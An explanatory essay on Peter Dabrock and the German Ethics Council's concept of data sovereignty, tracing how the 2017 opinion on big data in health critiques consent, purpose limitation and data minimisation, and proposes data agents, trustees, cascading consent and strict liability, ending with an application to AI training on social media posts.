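# Peter Dabrock on data sovereignty as the shaping of informational freedom

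## Why did Dabrock and the German Ethics Council think data protection needed rethinking?

Peter Dabrock is a German Protestant theologian and professor of systematic theology, with a focus on ethics, at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg. He joined the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) in April 2012, was one of its vice-chairs until 2016, and then chaired it until his second term ended in April 2020. On 30 November 2017 the Council published *Big Data und Gesundheit*, a long opinion on big data in health. The Council used "big data" to mean handling very large and varied quantities of data, at great speed, to find patterns in them. It argued that data protection law could no longer give people effective control over data about them, and proposed a new approach aimed at "data sovereignty", the responsible shaping of one's own informational freedom.

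The Council is an independent advisory body that works under a 2007 federal act. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, proposes half of the Council's 26 members, and the federal government proposes the other half. Members serve four-year terms, renewable once, and may not sit in a parliament or a government. Most are scientists, doctors, lawyers, philosophers or theologians. They write opinions with recommendations for politicians and legislators, either on request or on their own initiative. The recommendations are not binding, so an opinion's influence depends on its arguments and its authors' standing. Opinions are joint texts, so the 2017 diagnosis is the work of the whole Council, which Dabrock chaired at the time.

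The opinion took two and a half years, and the Council restarted work on it partway through. It began with a public conference in May 2015, which had 14 speakers and drew more than 500 people. A first working group did not finish before the Council's membership changed in 2016. It met 13 times, according to *Big Data und Gesundheit*, a set of slides by the legal scholar and Council member Steffen Augsberg (2017) for a meeting of the German, Austrian and Swiss ethics councils. A new group took over in the middle of 2016, widened the subject beyond wearable devices, met 27 times and kept only a few passages of the old draft. The Council also heard eight other experts, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi and Jan Philipp Albrecht, who had steered the European Union's new data protection regulation through the European Parliament.

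### The census judgment and the rules around it

The constitutional basis for German data protection comes from a dispute about a census. The Census Act of 1983 required households to answer a questionnaire and let the authorities use the answers for purposes beyond statistics, such as correcting municipal population registers. Citizens challenged the Act before the Federal Constitutional Court, which in December 1983 upheld the census itself but struck down the provisions allowing these other uses.

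The judges worried that computers can link details that look harmless on their own and reveal a good deal by combining them. The Court held that, under automated processing, no piece of data is "trivial" any more. The judges also worried that people would change their behavior if they could not tell what the state knew. Someone who expects officials to register attendance at a political meeting may stay at home, which harms both that person and democracy. The Court therefore rejected any legal order in which citizens can no longer know "who knows what about them, when and on what occasion".

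The German constitution, the Basic Law, contains no explicit right to data protection. The judges derived one from the general right of personality, which rests on the Basic Law's articles on human dignity and the free development of the personality. They called it informational self-determination, the right to decide, in principle, on the disclosure and use of one's personal data. Parliament may restrict this right for a sufficiently weighty public interest.

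The German Ethics Council praised the Court for sensing where technology was heading, but thought that its sentence about who knows what went too far, because it makes the right look like a kind of property in facts about oneself. The Council saw the right as a means of protecting privacy and freedom of action so that people can develop their personalities, which includes choosing what they show of themselves and to whom. It added that the constitution supplies only a framework. Legislators still have to balance the right against medical progress, good health care and the rights of others who want to use information, and the Council considered it a fallacy to treat the existing statutes as the only possible result. This allowed the Council to keep the right of 1983 intact while opening the statutes built around it to revision.

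By 2017 the most important of these statutes was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union had adopted in 2016 and which applied from May 2018. It covers only personal data, meaning data that relate to an identified or identifiable person. A hospital or company may process such data only with a legal permission or the person's consent, which must be voluntary, informed, unambiguous and given for a specific case. Purpose limitation means that the holder may use the data only for the purpose for which they were collected or a compatible one. Data minimisation means collecting only the data required for that purpose and deleting them once they are no longer required. Transparency means that people can demand to know what data a holder has on them and have those data corrected or deleted.

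The other rules depend on someone being able to state in advance the purpose for which data will be used. People consent to that purpose, it determines how much data is too much, and anyone who asks for access does so largely to check whether the holder has kept to it.

### Where the Council saw the rules fail

According to the Council, big data analysts often take data stored for one purpose and search them for another, or they gather data with no settled purpose and let algorithms look for useful connections. Nobody can name the eventual use when the data are collected. The requirement that data be necessary for the purpose therefore loses its force, since someone who may analyse data for any purpose can call every item necessary.

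The argument that purposes cannot be known in advance applies most strongly to commercial uses and less to university hospitals or cancer registries, because the law gives scientific research more room. As the Deutscher Ethikrat noted, a recital of the GDPR allows people to consent to whole areas of scientific research when researchers cannot yet specify the exact purpose. The new Federal Data Protection Act also permits some research without consent, after a weighing of interests.

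Informed consent is also difficult when nobody knows how data will later be used, because nobody can explain those uses to the person who is supposed to agree. Blanket consent to any use does not solve this, because the law does not accept it as valid. The Deutscher Ethikrat had doubts about consent even without big data. A signature can become a formality because privacy notices overwhelm readers with detail, patients know much less than the institutions treating them, and some medical services are available only to people who hand over their data.

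Timing is also a problem, because people give consent once, at the start. They can withdraw it later, but the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Big Data and Health* (2017), the official English summary of the opinion, describes them as no longer able to track their data. Each new purpose requires new consent in advance, and later approval cannot make unlawful processing lawful. The Council wanted to keep consent, but in a form that still works as data move.

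Big data conflicts more directly with data minimisation. It yields most when analysts can collect and link data almost without limit, and any deletion may remove a correlation that someone would otherwise have found. Applied in full, the rule would prevent much of what the technology can do, including the medical benefits the Council hoped for: more precise diagnosis, fewer needless treatments and earlier detection of disease. Yet the Council also conceded that the danger to informational self-determination grows with the volume of stored data. The conflict is therefore a reason to replace minimisation with another safeguard rather than simply drop it.

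Anonymous data fall outside data protection law, but personal data are hard to anonymise. The Council cited a finding that four imprecise points in space and time are enough to identify an individual with 95 per cent probability. A map service can often infer a user's home address because so many routes begin or end there, and search queries may then supply the name. Medical data are even harder to anonymise, because a genome is unique to its owner and a file that combines genetic, clinical and lifestyle data becomes more distinctive with each item added. Storing the items separately would remove the links that researchers are looking for.

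The law has not settled when data count as personal. The Deutscher Ethikrat reported that data protection authorities treated data as personal if any third party could restore the link to a person, while others held that data were personal only if the holder could do so with its own means. Better tools and larger stocks of data make re-identification easier every year, so a data set that counts as anonymous today may not later, even if its contents don't change.

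Health data raise a similar problem. The GDPR gives them special protection, which assumes that one can tell which data count as health data. The Council gave the example of someone who ignores the health insurer's bonus programme and regularly buys wine with a supermarket loyalty card. An algorithm may put this person in a high-risk group, with no record of the exercise they do without a fitness tracker or the vegetables they buy at the weekly market without a loyalty card. The shopping record has then become health information, and it is misleading. Almost any data can become health information, depending on who combines them with what, so the Council concluded that the sensitivity of data often cannot be fixed at the time of collection. Augsberg pointed out the irony that the law went on sorting data by sensitivity even though the Constitutional Court had declared in 1983 that no data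 are trivial.

That leaves the rights a person can use afterwards. These are considerable on paper, but people can exercise them only if they know whom to ask. The German Ethics Council described the information in circulation about a person as a scattered mosaic, and hardly anyone could list all the companies and institutions that hold a piece of it. Even someone who finds the right company may learn little, because the law protects its algorithms as trade secrets and few people could follow them anyway. People who don't know what data an organization holds about them can hardly demand that it correct or delete the data. The Council expected the same difficulty with the GDPR's new right to move one's data from one provider to another.

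Respondents to the Council's public survey had made a similar complaint. According to the survey report, the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Big Data und Gesundheit* (2018), they saw the linking of patient data as a challenge to informational self-determination, because it makes personal profiles possible and because data can hardly be deleted at a patient's request once copies are stored in many places. Several added that medicine cannot realise the benefits of big data without such linking, which is the same dilemma the Council faced.

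The survey cannot show how common these views were. From 15 February to 31 March 2017, the Council circulated three open questions through its mailing list, website and social media accounts, and sent them to people and organisations with a special connection to the subject. Participants selected themselves. The Council received 43 replies, 18 from private individuals and 25 on behalf of organisations, among them Bayer, Roche, consumer advice centres and data protection commissioners. Most respondents said they took part out of professional interest. The report groups their arguments but gives no percentages. Some companies and associations complained that data protection rules were too restrictive, while one anonymous respondent called for a moratorium and dismissed the survey as an alibi.

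The polls that the Deutscher Ethikrat collected in its opinion are better evidence of public attitudes, although they vary in quality. Across these polls, people worried most about losing control when their data reach third parties, especially for commercial purposes. In a representative survey by the industry association Bitkom, 60 per cent wanted to use an electronic patient record, and three quarters wanted to decide for themselves which doctors could see it. But a YouGov study found that a third of users were willing to share fitness and health data with an insurer in return for a financial advantage. People seem to want control over their data, but they also seem sometimes willing to trade it away.

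None of these failures proves that the law should change, since one can also give up a practice that conflicts with a rule. The Council recognized this and concluded only that anyone who wants neither to prohibit big data nor to accept a serious loss of protection must devise other forms of regulation. According to the Deutscher Ethikrat's press release *Ethikrat fordert eine an Datensouveränität orientierte Gestaltung von Big Data im Gesundheitsbereich* (2017), one member instead demanded that researchers and companies forgo big data wherever they cannot guarantee full data protection. The rest of the Council considered the benefits to patients and research too large to give up.

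Augsberg (2017) presented the legal chapter at the launch, recorded in *Pressekonferenz zur Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Big Data und Gesundheit“*. He credited the GDPR with clear improvements and admitted that legislators would have little appetite for another, deeper reform so soon, but he still held that the existing instruments needed additions and, in places, replacements. The Deutscher Ethikrat was a little more cautious in its summary, granting that the effect of the new rules remained to be seen. The Council had judged the regulation by its design, about six months before anyone had to comply with it.

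## What does shaping informational freedom mean, and how does it differ from informational self-determination?

The Council defined data sovereignty as the responsible shaping of informational freedom in a way that suits both the opportunities and the risks of big data. The German phrase, *informationelle Freiheitsgestaltung*, is about as unusual as the English, so it helps to take it word by word.

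Freedom here means the freedom to develop one's personality in exchange with others. People decide what to tell a doctor, a friend or an employer, and in a networked world they make many of these decisions by releasing or withholding data. In the full German text, the Deutscher Ethikrat added that this personal development must preserve privacy, a condition missing from the definition in the English summary. What people want to keep private depends on the setting, and the Council wanted privacy protection to adapt to the setting as well.

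Shaping informational freedom means that people can intervene effectively, according to their own preferences, in the constant flow of data relevant to them. A right that nobody can use in practice does not make intervention effective, and neither does a single decision at the start if the data keep moving for years afterwards.

People shape their informational freedom responsibly when they also consider solidarity and justice. The Deutscher Ethikrat saw data as a resource for society as well as an individual good, since medical research depends on many people's records. But this does not create a duty to share everything. The Council put people's freedom to live as they choose above a strict duty to avoid all health risks, and doubted that responsibility for one's health could justify continuous recording of one's lifestyle. It also raised the possibility that sovereignty might include giving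 up some controls, even the option to withdraw, out of regard for other people's vulnerability. This is the vaguest part of the definition, because the Council did not say how much weight solidarity has against a person's refusal.

### Sovereignty without absolute control or ownership

"Sovereignty" is a surprising word to apply to people who depend on doctors, insurers and technology firms. In the older sense, sovereignty belonged to God or an absolute ruler, who could do or permit anything without regard for other powers. The Council considered this model unrealistic for personal data, because hardly anyone can open and close access to all of their data at will. It preferred accounts that start from a person who has a body, lives among others and depends on them. Such a person can still have a good deal of control, but never complete control.

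The Council supported this with an argument from the history of religion. On one reading, monotheists attributed absolute sovereignty to God in protest against rulers, such as Egyptian pharaohs and Roman emperors, who claimed it for themselves. If absolute power belongs to God alone, no human being may hold it over another. The Council concluded that companies and researchers only have personal data on loan and may not do as they please with it. It used the same idea to reject the opposite extreme, in which individuals would have absolute power over all data about themselves. The argument works better as an illustration than as a proof, since a secular reader can object to domination without accepting its religious premise.

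The Council denied that data have an owner, although a loan usually implies one. Under German law people can own only physical things, which data are not, and data as such don't count as intellectual property either. The Council also thought ownership a poor model for the future because it implies a permanent, fixed relationship and an absolute power to exclude others. Many people may help to record, link and analyse the same data, and several of them may think of the result as theirs. The Council still wanted to recognise a flexible personal authority over data, and it recommended an interdisciplinary commission to work out legal rules for using data. It also mentioned proposals for a new property-like right in data that people generate through their behaviour. It therefore rejected ownership as a basis for data sovereignty but left the legal debate open, and Dabrock later returned to it.

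The Council also connected sovereignty with power. It worried about companies using data to influence people without their noticing, and cited a Facebook experiment from January 2012. For a week, researchers filtered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users without telling them, showing some fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. Users who saw fewer positive posts then wrote gloomier ones. The researchers defended the experiment by pointing to Facebook's terms, which allowed the use of data for studies. The Council replied that such terms might cover analyzing users' data but could not cover changing their mood. People can therefore agree to the use of their data and still lose self-determination because of how others use it.

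### How far the idea departs from the older right

The Council said its concept develops informational self-determination further. It did not call for "a total reorientation" of data protection or a lower level of protection, but it also denied that it was merely renaming the old rules. The constitutional right stays in place, but legislators and the organisations that handle data should put it into effect differently.

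Both concepts protect data only as a means of protecting people. But because almost any data can become sensitive later, the Council wanted regulators to look at how someone uses data rather than at what kind of data they are. *Datensouveränität* (Hummel, Braun and colleagues, 2021), a short book that Dabrock and Augsberg co-wrote, made this more precise. Its standard is controllability, meaning that people can steer who has access to data about them, for what purposes others process the data, and how the results affect their freedom.

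This also changes when a person acts. Hummel and colleagues call current data protection "input-oriented" because its main checks come when data enter a system. But analysts can re-identify people later, and they can also find a pattern in data that identify no one and apply it to someone who never supplied any data. Consent at collection cannot help that person. The Council had already asked for control throughout processing, and Hummel and colleagues extended this demand to the conclusions others draw.

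The Council placed the primary duty on organisations that collect, process and pass on data, which have the skills and the power to build working controls, although the word "sovereignty" may suggest that everyone must look after themselves. It criticised the usual notice-and-consent practice, which leaves individuals responsible for the consequences of terms they could neither understand nor negotiate. Individuals keep some duties, such as checking privacy settings and being wary of free offers. The less willing or able organisations are to act, the more the state should intervene, but voluntary commitments and certification come before detailed legislation as long as they work. This order places a lot of trust in companies, since those that profit from easy access to data would have to build the means of restricting it.

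The two concepts also treat data sharing differently. Traditional data protection requires a justification for processing personal data. The Council regarded willingness to share data as part of informational freedom, and Hummel and colleagues described data sovereignty as participatory as well as protective. A person can exercise this sovereignty by providing data for research, which can express solidarity with future patients, or by refusing to do so.

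This contrast is probably less sharp than it looks, because there are good reasons to think that the right of 1983 was never merely defensive. Hummel and colleagues come close to describing it as only a right to keep others out when they write that the shaping of informational freedom is more than a mere right of exclusion. The legal scholar Marion Albers, starting from the census judgment, reads the 1983 right as a many-layered bundle of legal obligations and entitlements, though she faulted the Constitutional Court for framing it too much as an individual's defence against intrusion. Martin Kutscha, a retired professor of public law, rejected that criticism in *Informationelle Selbstbestimmung* (2018), a review for the civil rights journal vorgänge. He pointed out that the judgment had called for procedural safeguards and independent data protection officers. The Court had also given the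 right a collective purpose, because a free democratic process depends on it.

Kutscha is right about what the judgment contains, but that doesn't fully answer Albers, who objects to its emphasis. A court can mention procedures and democracy and still treat the individual's veto as central. The Council was correcting a real imbalance if Albers is right, or recovering something already in the judgment if Kutscha is.

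In both cases the contrast between a defensive old right and a participatory new concept is too strong. The 1983 formula covers the disclosure and use of data, so people who give data to researchers are exercising the old right too. The Council itself read that right as a means of developing one's personality, and it defined the new concept in almost the same way. Hummel and colleagues concede that the basic idea was previously called informational self-determination. The Council's main additions are practical: control that continues after collection, and active support for people who want to share their data.

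### The Council's tools

The Council wanted the level of strictness to vary by area. It distinguished medical research and clinical practice, which already have fairly clear standards, from the very mixed market in apps and devices. The closer a commercial product comes to medicine, the stronger the case for holding it to medical standards of quality and confidentiality.

The simplest tool is a default setting that protects privacy. People often keep a device's original settings because they lack time, understanding or a visible alternative. The Council therefore wanted products to protect privacy from the outset and companies to explain what happens when a user changes the settings. The GDPR already contained rules on such defaults, so this recommendation mostly strengthens existing law.

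A more ambitious tool is the data agent, software that manages data according to a person's preferences so that they need not decide every case themselves. Third parties such as consumer associations could write sets of rules, which the agent would apply automatically when it exchanges data with a company's systems. For this to work, companies have to open technical interfaces to the agents. The Council wanted common standards for these interfaces, through self-regulation or legislation, and audits or certificates to confirm that the agents work properly.

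An agent would achieve little if data could be passed on but never withdrawn. The Council therefore asked that any system able to take in personal data also be able to delete them, wholly or partly, with well-founded exceptions. It suggested exempting aggregated data and statistical models if nobody can trace them back to an individual. When a company wants to pass data on, an app should ask the person for consent and let them restrict or revoke it fairly easily.

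Cascading consent comes from biobanks, which store tissue samples and related data for research that nobody can fully specify in advance. Some biobanks asked donors for blanket consent and made all later decisions themselves. Others developed dynamic consent, contacting participants about each new project, often through an online platform. But some participants preferred to hand over some of these decisions. Under the cascading model, participants therefore first choose how decisions will be made. They can ask to decide on every project, agree to broad categories of research, or delegate decisions to an ethics committee or other independent body. Some versions also allow them to release their data for any use. Participants can also refuse altogether, and they can switch between options later.

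The Deutscher Ethikrat called this model the current gold standard but noted that only pilot projects had used it so far and that wider use would take considerable organisational effort. If only some people consent, researchers also get less data. The Council acknowledged that a strict consent requirement can distort results, since the people who agree may differ from those who don't. It kept consent as the general rule for medicine and research and recommended cascading models even where the law allows research without consent.

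For people who want to give more, the Council proposed data donation, in which donors broadly consent to the use of their data in clinical and medical research without a narrowly fixed purpose. They would first have to learn about the possible consequences, including those for relatives. Hummel and colleagues argued that people can donate data without giving up control. Donors might grant access for a limited time and for certain purposes, stay informed about how researchers use the data, and keep the option to withdraw. In their view, people who give something for a cause usually care what becomes of it. Their version fits the definition of data sovereignty better than the Council's proposal does, because donors can continue to intervene.

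Hummel and colleagues also made dynamic consent the central mechanism of data sovereignty. Their version ranges from consent for a single project to blanket consent in certain areas, and it lets people revise their preferences as the uses of their data change. They don't regard it as a cure-all and want other safeguards around it.

Data trustees are independent bodies that stand between the people whom data concern and those who want to use the data. The Council hoped that they would reduce imbalances of power and conflicts of interest, particularly when the user is a company such as Google or Amazon. It said little about what trustees would do from day to day. Hummel and colleagues distinguish several possible jobs:

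- A trustee may pseudonymise data before researchers receive them.
- A trustee may compare proposed uses with a person's stated preferences, and then either release the data or ask for consent.
- A trustee may suggest uses that the person had not considered, which raises the question of who is liable for bad advice.
- A trustee may take decisions on the person's behalf.
- A trustee may market data rights collectively, much as a German collecting society does for authors.

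These jobs need different legal rules. The law of agency presupposes a legal transaction, but German lawyers have traditionally not treated consent to data processing as one. It is therefore uncertain whether a trustee can validly consent for someone else. Hummel and colleagues think the law can develop to allow this, and they call for a statutory basis.

Strict liability would deal with harm that consent fails to prevent. The GDPR gives people compensation when someone uses their data without authority, but the Council found a gap where the use is authorised. Suppose a company lawfully uses someone's data, the data are traced back to that person, and an insurer then refuses to cover them. The person has no claim for damages, even if the company profited. The Council therefore proposed considering liability that applies whether or not the use was authorised, except where the damage was unavoidable.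 Any cap on payments should be high enough for large companies to notice. This is one of the Council's strongest proposals, because it does not require the person to have foreseen anything. Hummel and colleagues added that complaints need quick answers, and suggested that the burden of proof might fall on the organisation.

### An illustration: heart-rate data from a watch

In a hypothetical case, Maria buys a watch that records her heart rate and sends the readings to an app company. University researchers studying irregular heartbeats would like to use the readings, and a private insurer offers a discount to customers who share their heart-rate data.

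Under one-time consent, Maria accepts the app firm's terms when she sets up the watch. She can't negotiate them or use the app without accepting them. She can later withdraw her consent and request deletion, but she has to find out who else holds copies. The research project needs a new legal basis, because she agreed only to fitness tracking. Either someone asks her again, or the project relies on a statutory permission for research, in which case she has no say. The insurer asks for her consent once, in return for the discount. She can withdraw it later, but by then the insurer may have classed her as a high risk. If it was authorised to use the readings, she can't claim compensation for the consequences.

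Under the Council's model, the watch arrives with protective settings. Through her data agent, Maria allows the app firm to use the readings for training advice but requires it to delete them after six months. If she changes her mind sooner, the firm's system must be able to remove them. For the research project, she can decide herself, approve heart research in general, let an ethics committee choose, or donate her data to medical research. A trustee can hold the readings and control the researchers' access. The agent blocks transfers to the insurer unless Maria allows them, and she can revoke her permission. If the insurer rejects her application on the basis of an algorithm, it must give her an individual explanation she can understand, and she can complain free of charge. Strict liability might also cover losses from authorised uses, depending on how legislators drafted it.

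The model gives Maria many more opportunities to act, most of all with the research project. It helps her less with the insurer, because her agent can enforce her refusal but she still loses the discount, however healthily she lives. The Council itself described such customers as disadvantaged simply for exercising their right to informational self-determination.

The insurer may not need her readings. It could learn from other customers' watches that people of her age and occupation often develop heart trouble, and raise her premium on that basis, leaving her data agent with nothing to block. Hummel and colleagues propose that data protection law should cover such patterns, at the latest when someone applies them to a particular person. They discuss a right to reasonable inferences, which would require the insurer to justify its conclusion, and explanations that tell Maria what would have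 to be different for her to get another result. She could then challenge the premium, but she could not stop the insurer from learning about her from other people's data.

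## How did Dabrock extend the idea beyond health data?

Within a year of the Council's opinion, Dabrock was applying data sovereignty to digital technology in general, at first with co-authors. In *Sovereignty and Data Sharing*, Hummel, Braun and colleagues (2018) proposed it as a standard for governing all information and communication technology. Patrik Hummel and Matthias Braun worked with Dabrock in Erlangen, and Augsberg was the other co-author. The extension was small, because the Council had already found that almost any data can become health information.

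The authors called people sovereign over data when they can state and enforce claims to power over data about themselves. They thought such a claim deserves respect only if it is legitimate, which depends on what the person demands and on their relationship to those who have to comply. If the demand is arbitrary or unreasonably selfish, sovereignty becomes despotism. People therefore have to negotiate the extent of their sovereignty with others. The authors did not say who decides when negotiation fails, which matters most when the other side is a large company.

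### Why privacy is not enough

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher the Council had consulted, describes privacy as friction that slows the flow of information. Hummel and colleagues wanted people to be able to reduce this friction as well as increase it. They found even the more social accounts of privacy incomplete. Under "contextual integrity", for instance, information flows properly when it follows the norms of its setting, but the account does not cover a positive entitlement to share it.

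They gave two reasons for such an entitlement. The first is identity. Floridi regards people as "inforgs", organisms made up partly of information, so in his view a breach of privacy damages who they are. Hummel and colleagues added that people also become who they are by sharing. When Odysseus returns to Ithaca, Penelope recognises him because he knows something only the two of them know. The second reason is that sharing can benefit others. In a rare disease, one patient's decision to share data can directly affect other patients' treatment. Like the Council, Hummel and colleagues did not go as far as proposing a duty to share.

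Penelope and Odysseus share a secret only with each other, whereas friends who exchange secrets on a platform also give them to a company. The need for intimacy is therefore a reason to let people communicate, but not to let the company analyse what they say. The medical argument does support large collections of data, but only where the benefit to others is comparable to that in medicine.

The wider scope also made some familiar remedies look weak. Tiered consent lets people approve broad areas of use, but those areas merge once someone links the data. Publishing an algorithm's code does not help people who can't read it. Hummel and colleagues preferred requiring companies to disclose an algorithm's purpose, so that outsiders can test whether it works as advertised and whether it discriminates. They also asked legislators to keep markets competitive, because even good information is of little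 use to people who have no alternative service.

They were interested in using blockchains, shared ledgers that are hard to alter, to record who has consented to what. But they noted that a few groups of operators dominated the bitcoin network, which its designers had meant to be decentralised. A permanent ledger also makes it hard to meet the Council's demand that systems be able to delete data.

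### "Onlife" and the gradual loss of freedom

Dabrock made the broader case in his own name in June 2019, in the closing lecture at a conference of Societas Ethica, a European society for research in ethics. He asked who may draw the line between legitimate and illegitimate behaviour when a state uses technology to monitor and guide its citizens, according to the conference report in epd-Dokumentation's *Digital Humanity* (2020). His essay on the same theme, *From data protection to data sovereignty* (2019), first appeared online in the theological journal Cursor_.

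The essay takes the word "onlife" from Floridi, who coined it because people can no longer separate life online from life offline. Dabrock wrote that a person who switches off a smartphone or throws it away still lives in a monitored and networked world.

Dabrock's first example was a Facebook tool that estimated from users' posts, messages and likes whether they might be suicidal. It then offered to inform friends, listed telephone hotlines and gave quick advice. Users had agreed to this somewhere in the terms and conditions. Dabrock thought the tool might save lives, but might also traumatise people or even push them towards suicide. He left open whether it was the least bad option available. His second example was China's social credit system, which he described as rewarding approved behaviour and excluding people who misbehave. His evidence here was weaker. He cited a magazine article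 on how the West had misunderstood the system and called the article less one-sided, but he kept the alarming description in his main text.

Dabrock feared that digitalisation could restrict freedom in small steps and reach a point of no return before people noticed. He described three trends that might reinforce one another:

- In the economy, automation threatens the educated middle class whose way of life has supported democracy. Meanwhile a few platforms grow ever larger, because pattern recognition works better on larger stocks of data. People may come to understand freedom as choosing among options that a company has prepared for them.
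- In public life, social media reward emotion, because sympathy and outrage keep users on the platform, where they see advertising. Dabrock rejected the simple story of filter bubbles. Voters of the right-wing party AfD do see mainstream news, he wrote, but they take it as confirmation of what they already believe.
- In personal life, prediction systems influence people deeply without their noticing. Dabrock objected to a remark by Google's Eric Schmidt that people perhaps shouldn't do things they want to hide. He thought that art, and life generally, would be dull if everyone gave up their uncontrolled sides.

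Some of these forecasts are shaky. Dabrock credited the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne with saying that almost two-thirds of occupations in countries such as the United States were at risk, but their own estimate was 47 per cent of American jobs. He did mention that later forecasts were much more moderate. The idea of a point of no return is also hard to test, because if the loss happens in steps too small to notice, almost any new service can count as one of them. The warning is more useful as a reason to watch the cumulative effect of many services, which separate consent forms can't show.

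### Machines that object for people

Dabrock adopted the Council's remedy, control over data that continues after collection, and presented the term "data sovereignty" as a sign of this change. He mainly added a more concrete account of how data agents and data trustees might work together, because people kept asking him how to put the idea into practice.

In Dabrock's account, a person enters preferences in an app and can change them at any time. A data agent sits at the interfaces through which companies obtain data. It tracks the data's transmission and later processing, and notifies the trustee when a company uses the data in a way the person dislikes. The trustee's system then objects automatically. The company's system may reject the objection, and the trustee's system may raise a new one. This exchange takes milliseconds, as in automated share trading. If the systems can't resolve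 the dispute, people take over and consider legal action.

Dabrock believed that this was already possible with limited technical effort. That seems optimistic, because an agent at an interface can detect which data leave it but can follow later processing only if the company opens its systems to inspection. The hard part is making companies do this, which software cannot do.

Dabrock himself raised two other objections. Rich people might pay for a skilled trustee while others get one that gives up after the first refusal. Politicians might also use the system to suppress reports about themselves, an example of the despotism warned of in the 2018 paper. He replied that governments should watch the market and limit unfair differences in power, and that trustees must respect freedom of expression and of the press. He acknowledged that these replies leave most of the problem for law and politics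 to solve.

This is why he wanted governance on several levels. He thought technical procedures, legal rules and economic incentives all mattered, but would fail without a culture that values competition, a shared public sphere and people who deviate from the norm. He wanted schools to teach judgment and tolerance of ambiguity as well as programming. His own reading list was the Bible, *Faust*, mathematics and one or two foreign languages, and a friend added music.

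The theological argument belongs to this cultural level. Christians believe that God made human beings in his image, and the theologian Eberhard Jüngel called God the mystery of the world. Dabrock inferred that every human being also has a secret side, which limits how far anyone may reduce a person to calculation. He used the doctrine of sin to draw attention to human weakness, and took from the promise of reconciliation the idea that people realise freedom in relationships. He saw churches as one participant among others in public debate, with no claim to privilege.

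Readers who don't share these beliefs have no reason to accept the inference from God's mystery to a person's secrecy. But the practical proposals don't depend on that inference, since human dignity can support the same limit on prediction. The theology does help explain why Dabrock never described sovereignty as complete self-sufficiency.

### Controllability instead of control

Dabrock presented the idea to AI researchers in February 2020, at a conference on AI, ethics and society in New York. In the abstract of his keynote, *How to Put the Data Subject's Sovereignty into Practice* (Dabrock, 2020), he defined data sovereignty as people's "controllability [not control (!)]" over the use of their data throughout the processing cycle.

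Controllability requires only that a person be able to intervene, but at every stage. It is roughly like using cruise control, where the driver does not work the accelerator all the time but can see the speed and take over at any moment. Full control over data would mean deciding every use, which nobody has the time or knowledge to do.

Dabrock saw a choice between pretending that the world before "onlife" could return and participating responsibly in the digital world. He wrote that the "old fashioned" principles of informed consent, purpose limitation and data minimisation could no longer safeguard informational self-determination. This sounds more radical than the joint 2021 book, which kept consent at the centre in a more flexible form. The abstract links controllability to the AI ethics principles of explainability, which lets people learn why a system reached a result, and enforceability,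 which lets them act on what they learn. It also includes protecting innovation and social cohesion among its aims, but does not specify whether these or a person's wishes should yield when they conflict.

The latest of these texts is Cursor_'s 2022 edition of the 2019 essay, which still describes China's social credit system as due "by 2020". Dabrock's argument about AI therefore comes from a time when people worried mainly about systems that classify people and predict their behaviour. Chatbots trained on enormous collections of text raise a somewhat different problem.

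### Whose sovereignty?

As the idea spread, the meaning of its name became less clear. In *Data sovereignty* (2021), a literature review in Big Data & Society, Hummel, Braun, Dabrock and colleagues examined 341 publications. They counted how often terms such as "data sovereignty", "digital sovereignty" and "cyber sovereignty" occurred, and mapped whom each term concerned.

Hummel and colleagues summarised the results in a short book the same year. Some writers attribute data sovereignty to consumers, others to whole populations or countries. Some treat it as a right, others as an ability or a condition that legislation creates, and most change the definition without mentioning the alternatives. Indigenous peoples in the United States, Canada and Australia use the term for control over how others collect, analyse and interpret data about them. They base this claim on their recognition as peoples,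 so the claim belongs neither to individual consumers nor to the state they live in.

Dabrock and his co-authors found similar confusion in demands for data ownership, and distinguished four dimensions along which these demands differ:

- Some people want true property rights, while others want only some of the powers that owners usually have, such as deciding who gets access.
- Some want to sell their data, while others consider data too closely bound up with the person to be sold.
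- Some mainly want protection from others, while others want a part in research and other common projects.
- Some make claims for individuals, while others make them for groups or the public.

To explain what these demands have in common, the authors used a debate between the philosophers Nancy Fraser and Axel Honneth about whether justice concerns the distribution of resources, the recognition of persons, or both. They proposed that people who call for data ownership want both a fairer share of what data produce and recognition as people whose lives the data affect. If so, telling them that the law recognises no property in data doesn't address their demands. But people can achieve one aim without the other. Those who sell their data get a share of the profits but may lose any say in what happens to the data next, so payment can't replace controllability.

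The digital sovereignty of states is a separate matter. Hummel and colleagues already drew this distinction in 2018, with the example of a government that stores its data in a foreign cloud and may lose control of it. Floridi's *The Fight for Digital Sovereignty* covers the dispute over whether European countries should let the Chinese company Huawei build their 5G networks. A paper published by Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank (2026), called for faster European development of chips, cloud services, AI, quantum computing and robotics.

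States can succeed at this without giving their citizens any more say. A hospital could move its records from an American cloud to a German one and still never ask its patients about research. Conversely, an American company could offer its users excellent controls. The political debate often overlooks this difference. In *KI als Gesellschaftspolitik* (November 2026), the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, which campaigns for digital rights, welcomed Chancellor Friedrich Merz's statement that AI is a matter of social policy. But it complained that his government's digital policy was mostly industrial policy and that dependence on large technology companies was growing.

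For Dabrock in 2019, Europe's power to act mattered because it could protect the self-determination of individuals. He saw Europe as caught between the United States and China, and worried about Chinese companies with a background in state surveillance gaining influence over people worldwide. He placed his hopes in court rulings, the GDPR, planned rules on electronic privacy and the European Commission's competition policy, and did not ask for European chips or clouds.

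### Can people steer a model trained on their posts?

In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne let Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, train AI on German users' public posts, though users had a right to object. None of Dabrock's texts discussed above covers this case, so applying controllability to it goes beyond what he wrote.

The right to object gives users some power before training, because they can keep their own posts out. But Meta may use the posts of anyone who does nothing, including people who never heard of the plan, whereas the Council had wanted default settings to protect privacy. An objection may also fail to keep out what friends have publicly posted about the person objecting. And it works only when data enter the system, a kind of check that Dabrock considered insufficient.

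Users can steer much less of what happens to their data once a model has been trained on it. A model stores what it has learned across billions of numbers, and nobody can simply find one user's posts among them and delete them. Meta can remove the posts from its training data and leave them out of the next model. It would have to retrain the existing model to remove their influence, or use approximate methods whose success is hard to verify. Dabrock's data agent would have no separate flow of data to follow. If Meta also published the model for others to download, it could not recall the copies.

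Meta can still influence the model's behaviour by blocking answers that reveal personal details and correcting false statements about someone, and courts can award compensation for harm. These measures fit Dabrock's emphasis on how the results of processing affect people. But if one model serves both a translation tool and advertising, for example, users still could not allow Meta to use their posts for the first and refuse the second.

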